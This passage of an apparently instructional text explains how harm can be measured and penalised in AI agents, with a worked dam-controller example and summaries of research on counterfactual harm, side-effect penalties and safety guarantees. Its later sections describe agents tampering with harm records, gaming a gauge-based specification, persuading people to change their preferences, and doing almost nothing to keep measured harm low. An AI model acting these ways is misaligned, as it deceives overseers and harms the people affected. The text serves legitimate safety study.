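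The formula is sensible as a rough guide, but it gives up the main advantage of Nash's rule, which was supposed to make a common scale unnecessary. Subtracting computing time from a product of the farmers' utilities requires a scale that covers both. If we double Ana's utilities, the products double but the amounts subtracted for computing time stay the same, so a simulation that wasn't worth running can become worthwhile although nothing about the farmers has changed.

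The product also needs a safeguard against harm. An action that leaves both farmers 30 worse off has a product of (−30) × (−30) = 900, higher than any of the dam's options. Levine and colleagues define a contract as something that leaves each party better off than its best outside option, which excludes this action. A system using the formula would have to check that condition separately for each person before multiplying.

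## Building a measure of harm into an artificial agent

A designer who wants an artificial agent to avoid harm has to define harm in a way the agent can calculate. The agent can then lower its score for causing harm, lower its score for changing the world whether or not anyone minds, or reject any action that is too likely to cause harm.

### Harm as a cost

The harm-penalised utility in *Counterfactual harm* subtracts a multiple of the harm from the user's utility:

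V = U − λ × h

Here U is the user's utility, h is the counterfactual harm compared with a default action, and λ is the agent's harm aversion.

Suppose the dam's controller serves only Ana, and holding is the default. A release raises her expected utility from 52 to 63 but has an expected harm of 14, so the controller releases only if:

63 − 14λ > 52, which means λ < 11/14, or about 0.79

If releasing is the default instead, holding scores 52 − 25λ and releasing scores 63, so the controller releases however harm-averse it is. Now suppose holding is the default, the controller can also share the water, and it serves both farmers by adding their utilities. It shares only if λ is below 1. Above that, it doesn't share because Ben's expected loss is 4.5, even though Ana's expected gain is twice as large.

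An agent that avoids harm can behave differently from one that avoids risk. *Counterfactual harm* gives the example of Alice, who has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return her $80. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the trade. Once that multiple exceeds about 0.003, it cancels the investment to avoid ordinary market fluctuations. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, so it never cancels, because cancelling would cost Alice money whenever the market did well.

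But the harm-averse assistant isn't necessarily cautious. Multiplying the investment by 20 raises the expected return to $2,000, with an expected harm of about $158. The assistant prefers this to the safe trade unless λ is above about 12. Alice has a 16% chance of a negative return either way, but her losses would be 20 times as large.

### When conditions change

*Counterfactual harm* defines an action as strictly harmful if some other action would do less expected harm without lowering expected utility. In any environment, an agent that maximises harm-penalised utility never chooses such an action if the weight on harm, λ, is positive, because the other action would score higher.

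Most machine learning uses objectives that score only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. *Counterfactual harm* proves that for any such objective, some change in the environment would make a strictly harmful action score at least as well as every other action. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't solve the problem. The proof requires a default action and at least two others, and it assumes that the user's preference between any two actions depends on how they turn out.

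The two treatments with equal death rates show why. Only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it, and a designer could steer an agent away from it by scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. But suppose the disease changes so that the treatments swap effects. Both death rates are still 20%, so the agent's data look the same and it still chooses treatment 1, which now kills, of every hundred patients it treats, ten who would have lived without it.

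The theorem shows that a change like this is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. An agent with the right objective, one that penalises harm, also needs the right causal model. It would make this mistake too unless it found out how each treatment now worked, which it couldn't learn from death rates.

### Choosing a dose

*Counterfactual harm* also used the penalty to choose a daily dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. It used a statistical model of the drug's effects from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, set utility equal to the reduction in symptoms, and treated taking no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg. With λ at 100, described in the paper as appropriate for medicine, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small improvements in symptoms came with large increases in harm. One lower dose halved the expected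 harm while reducing the average effect by only 0.2%, and another cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%.

These figures come from a model, and nobody gave patients the lower doses to check them. "Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug, so side effects don't count. The model must also assume how the same patient would respond to two different doses, which trials can't show. The experiment is good evidence that a harm penalty can matter a lot near an optimum, but weak evidence about the right dose.

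Penalising variance would also lower the dose in this model. But suppose untreated patients' symptoms vary widely and higher doses reduce that variation. *Counterfactual harm* shows that an agent penalising variance would then choose a dose with a smaller average effect and more expected harm than the dose with the largest average effect.

### Training a program to avoid harm

In 2026 Li and colleagues trained programs to make a series of treatment decisions with a harm penalty. Their method has two stages:

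1. Estimate each action's harm rate, which is the probability that it leaves a patient worse off than a reference action would, and subtract β times that rate from the recorded outcome.
2. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes to find the treatment rule with the highest long-run total.

Because the penalty changes only the data, a designer can use it with many existing algorithms.

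Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 HIV patients, each with 60 months of measurements. They call the dataset "real-world", but the patients are synthetic. The program chose among four combinations of drugs, one of which was the reference. If we assume no correlation between a patient's results under different treatments, the estimates are:

| Treatment rule | Average outcome | Harm rate |
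|---|---|---|
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Learned with β = 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| Learned with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |
| Random choice | 3.36 | 33.9% |
| Treatments in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |

With β at 5, the penalty cuts the harm rate by about 70% but lowers the average outcome by 16%, although Li and colleagues say the method reduces harm without compromising effectiveness. Whether the reduction in harm justifies the lower average outcome depends on how we weigh harm against benefit.

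The test also uses the same kind of harm estimate that the program learned from, so it can't show whether that estimate is wrong. Li and colleagues repeated the test with assumed correlations of 0.5 and 1, and the penalty still reduced harm. However, they report the same harm rate, 26.8%, in all three cases for the rule learned without a penalty, even though harm depends on the correlation in their formula. The comparison therefore seems to show how the assumed correlation affects training, but not how it affects the measurement of harm.

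### Penalties for side effects

A harm penalty requires the designer to know whose utility to protect. In the late 2010s, several researchers tried to avoid this by penalising agents for unnecessary changes to their surroundings. A robot crossing a room should go around a vase even if nobody has told it that vases matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave these penalties a general form:

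score = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

The weight β has to be large enough to protect the vase but small enough to let a robot break eggs for an omelette.

Earlier methods measured deviation by how hard it was to get back to the baseline state. After any irreversible change, this penalty reaches its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. This penalty is the average, over all possible states of the world, of how much harder the agent has made each state to reach:

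penalty = average over states s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s now)

A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already in it, falls as the agent needs more steps to reach it, and is 0 if the agent can't reach it. Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach, so the penalty is larger. The measure doesn't use anyone's utility function, and it weights every state equally.

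The choice of baseline causes problems here too. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change. In a simulated sushi restaurant described by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. In another simulation, it earns a reward by taking a vase off a belt, then puts the vase back to be smashed because the vase would have broken without the agent.

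Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. They also predicted what would follow from each choice, so that an agent couldn't escape the penalty by putting a vase on a belt that would break it two steps later. They tested the combinations of baseline and penalty in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. An agent penalized by relative reachability with the step-by-step baseline didn't interfere, undo its own work or ignore the size of a change. They didn't claim these three failures were the only ways a penalty could go wrong.

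Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a related method, which they introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their penalty is the average change in how well the agent could pursue each of a list of other objectives:

penalty = average over objectives of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents in gridworlds behaved conservatively and still did their tasks even when the objectives on the list were random. This is probably because breaking things or getting trapped makes many objectives harder to achieve. But the penalty protects the agent's own abilities, not other people's. If the controller could flood Ana's fields without losing any options of its own, the penalty based on random objectives might be very small.

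A designer who knows other people's utility functions can include them directly in the agent's objective. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari et al., 2021) describes agents of this kind, which take account of the value other agents can expect in future.

To compare these approaches, suppose that releasing the water gains the controller 50 units of its own objective and that it has no further choices afterwards. If the list of objectives consists of the farmers' utility functions, the value attainable for each farmer is just that farmer's expected utility. These are the penalties for a release compared with a hold, averaged over the two farmers:

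| What the penalty counts | Penalty | Weight above which the controller holds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected counterfactual harm | (14 + 17)/2 = 15.5 | 3.2 |
| Any change in expected utility | (11 + 17)/2 = 14 | 3.6 |
| Falls in expected utility only | (0 + 17)/2 = 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Net fall in the farmers' total | (17 − 11)/2 = 3 | 16.7 |

The second row uses Turner's formula, which makes little sense as a measure of harm because it counts Ana's gain of 11 against the release. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that penalising increases as well as decreases helps remove incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. In the last row, the controller adds the farmers' future value to its own objective. This gives it a reason to help people as well as to leave them alone, but Ana's gain cancels most of Ben's loss.

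Later work was more guarded about these penalties. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. It also warned that the penalty might make an agent worse at its main task, which would tempt competing companies to cut corners. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) found the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but concluded that important problems remained unsolved.

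One practical problem is choosing the weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts it while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes happen in the long run. This is better than guessing a weight in advance, but it doesn't limit how bad those outcomes are, and somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as undesirable.

### Harm as a forbidden event

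An agent with a penalty for harm will still cause any amount of it if the reward is large enough. A designer who finds this unacceptable can set a limit on the probability of harm and have the agent reject every action that exceeds it.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building AI systems this way, with three components:

- **a safety specification**, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
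- **a world model**, which predicts the effects of what the system does
- **a verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The approach has been compared to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

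The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

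The guarantee also covers only the harms in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that it is hard to write down what it means for a chatbot never to give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world. A designer can use an easier measure instead, but one that tracks harm in ordinary cases may stop tracking it once an agent optimises for it. For example, if the specification measured flooding by a single gauge on Ana's land, the controller could meet it by sending the water around the gauge.

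### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how to put an upper limit on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members each have a theory, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' estimates could hide a minority's correct warning. The highest estimate can't be too low, because one member is correct, but relying on it could let one eccentric member block every action. They therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible given the evidence.

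To choose these theories, we rank them from most to least probable. We keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose there are three theories about the chance of a wet year, which is also the probability that Ana falls below 30 after a release:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of a wet year |
|---|---|---|
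| A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The average estimate is 0.16. With α at 0.2, we keep theories A and B, and the highest estimate is 0.2. With α at 0.05, we keep all three theories, and the highest estimate is 0.4. If the controller must reject any action with more than a 0.25 probability of harm, it may release the water when α is 0.2 but not when α is 0.05.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays among the plausible ones at every step with probability at least 1 − α/P, where P is the probability we gave the true theory before any evidence. If we gave each theory 1/3, this lower bound is 40% when α is 0.2 and 85% when α is 0.05. There is no guarantee if the true theory wasn't on the list.

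A strong guarantee can make an agent almost useless. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in 10,000 runs of a simulated game in which a program chose up to 25 times among ten options. The rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no features, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the run. With a very small α, the rule rejected almost every action, so the program caused few explosions but earned little reward. Explosions were common when α was close to 1, because the rule rejected few actions. The ten features had 1,024 possible combinations, all equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005.

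Averaging the theories' estimates prevented all explosions when the limit on harm was strict enough. Averaging has no comparable guarantee, but it was a reasonable alternative in this game.

Even a correct limit on the risk of each action can allow a large total risk. As Bengio and colleagues point out, 25 actions that each have a 0.1 probability of causing death together have a probability of about 0.93 of doing so. A designer who cares about the whole run has to limit the total risk across all actions.

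The method also limits the probability of harm itself, while the definition of danger measures an increase over a baseline. If the limit were 0.15 and the controller served only Ana, it would have to reject a release, which leaves her below 30 with probability 0.2. The gates would then stay shut, and that hold leaves her below 30 with probability 0.3. For an agent that can't avoid affecting people, a limit on the increase in risk seems better.

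Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that can tamper with the record of harm. Two theories, that the record shows real harm and that it shows only recorded harm, fit the data equally well until somebody falsifies the record. A cautious enough rule keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to tamper if tampering is harmful under the theory about real harm. After a successful attempt, the false record becomes evidence for the wrong theory.

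### Inferring expected harm from behaviour

If we can't build a measure of harm into an agent, we can infer from its behaviour only a range for how much harm it expects to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world that correctly predicts the results of each action in the environment where we observe the agent.

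An agent's choices give only a range for its estimate of counterfactual harm, much as death rates from a trial give only a range for the harm itself. If a medical program has the death rates with and without treatment 2, its estimate of the share of patients harmed by the treatment might be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The program would make the same choices with any estimate in that range, so we can't tell which one it uses by watching it.

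Fairness is harder to infer from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues treat an agent as fair if it expects the same person to do equally well if only a protected attribute, such as race, were different. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this expectation, so observers can never conclude from behaviour alone that an agent means to be unfair in this sense.

Predicting what an agent will do in a new environment can be just as difficult. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns which of two treatments works better, and then doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the program did before, but they lead to opposite treatments for the new patients. If we know only that the environment has changed, but not how, we can't rule out any choice. Safety tests can therefore show how much harm an agent causes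 under test conditions, but we need to know something about its causal model to say how much harm it expects to cause elsewhere.

### Signs that a measure of harm is failing

An agent can keep its measured harm low by doing very little. Suppose the controller must reject any action with a probability above 0.25 of leaving at least one farmer below 30. The probability is 0.3 for a hold and 0.5 for a release, so the controller must reject both, but the gates still have to be either open or shut. Warning signs include a high rate of rejected actions and repeated returns to the default when people would clearly do better otherwise. An agent that always takes the default action does no harm by definition, so an auditor should also measure its results against a different baseline.

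An agent can also shift harm to people whom the measure leaves out. If the controller serves only Ana and has a harm aversion of 0.5, a release scores 63 − 7 = 56, which is better than 52, so it releases the water. Ben's expected harm from the release is 17, but the score leaves it out. Harm can also shift within one person, as when a program reduces a patient's symptoms and ignores side effects. In either case, the sign is that recorded harm falls while complaints or losses rise among people, or in aspects of their lives, that the measure doesn't cover. Somebody else has to collect data on those complaints and losses, because the agent's own records won't include them.

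The hardest failure to detect may be an agent that changes what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system rewarded through human feedback might take control of the feedback instead of doing what people wish. It could do this just by persuading people. With a default utility of 30, a release has an expected harm to Ben of 3. If the controller persuades him that a utility of 20 is normal, the expected harm drops to 0, although his crop still fails in a dry year. We should be suspicious if people's stated preferences move towards whatever is easy for the agent to provide, especially if the change is greatest among those who deal with it most and their health or income doesn't improve.

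A designer can guard against this by measuring harm with preferences recorded before the agent started work. But if Ben later plants a crop that needs less water, a measure based on his old preferences will overstate how much a release harms him. Someone other than the agent should then decide whether to update them.
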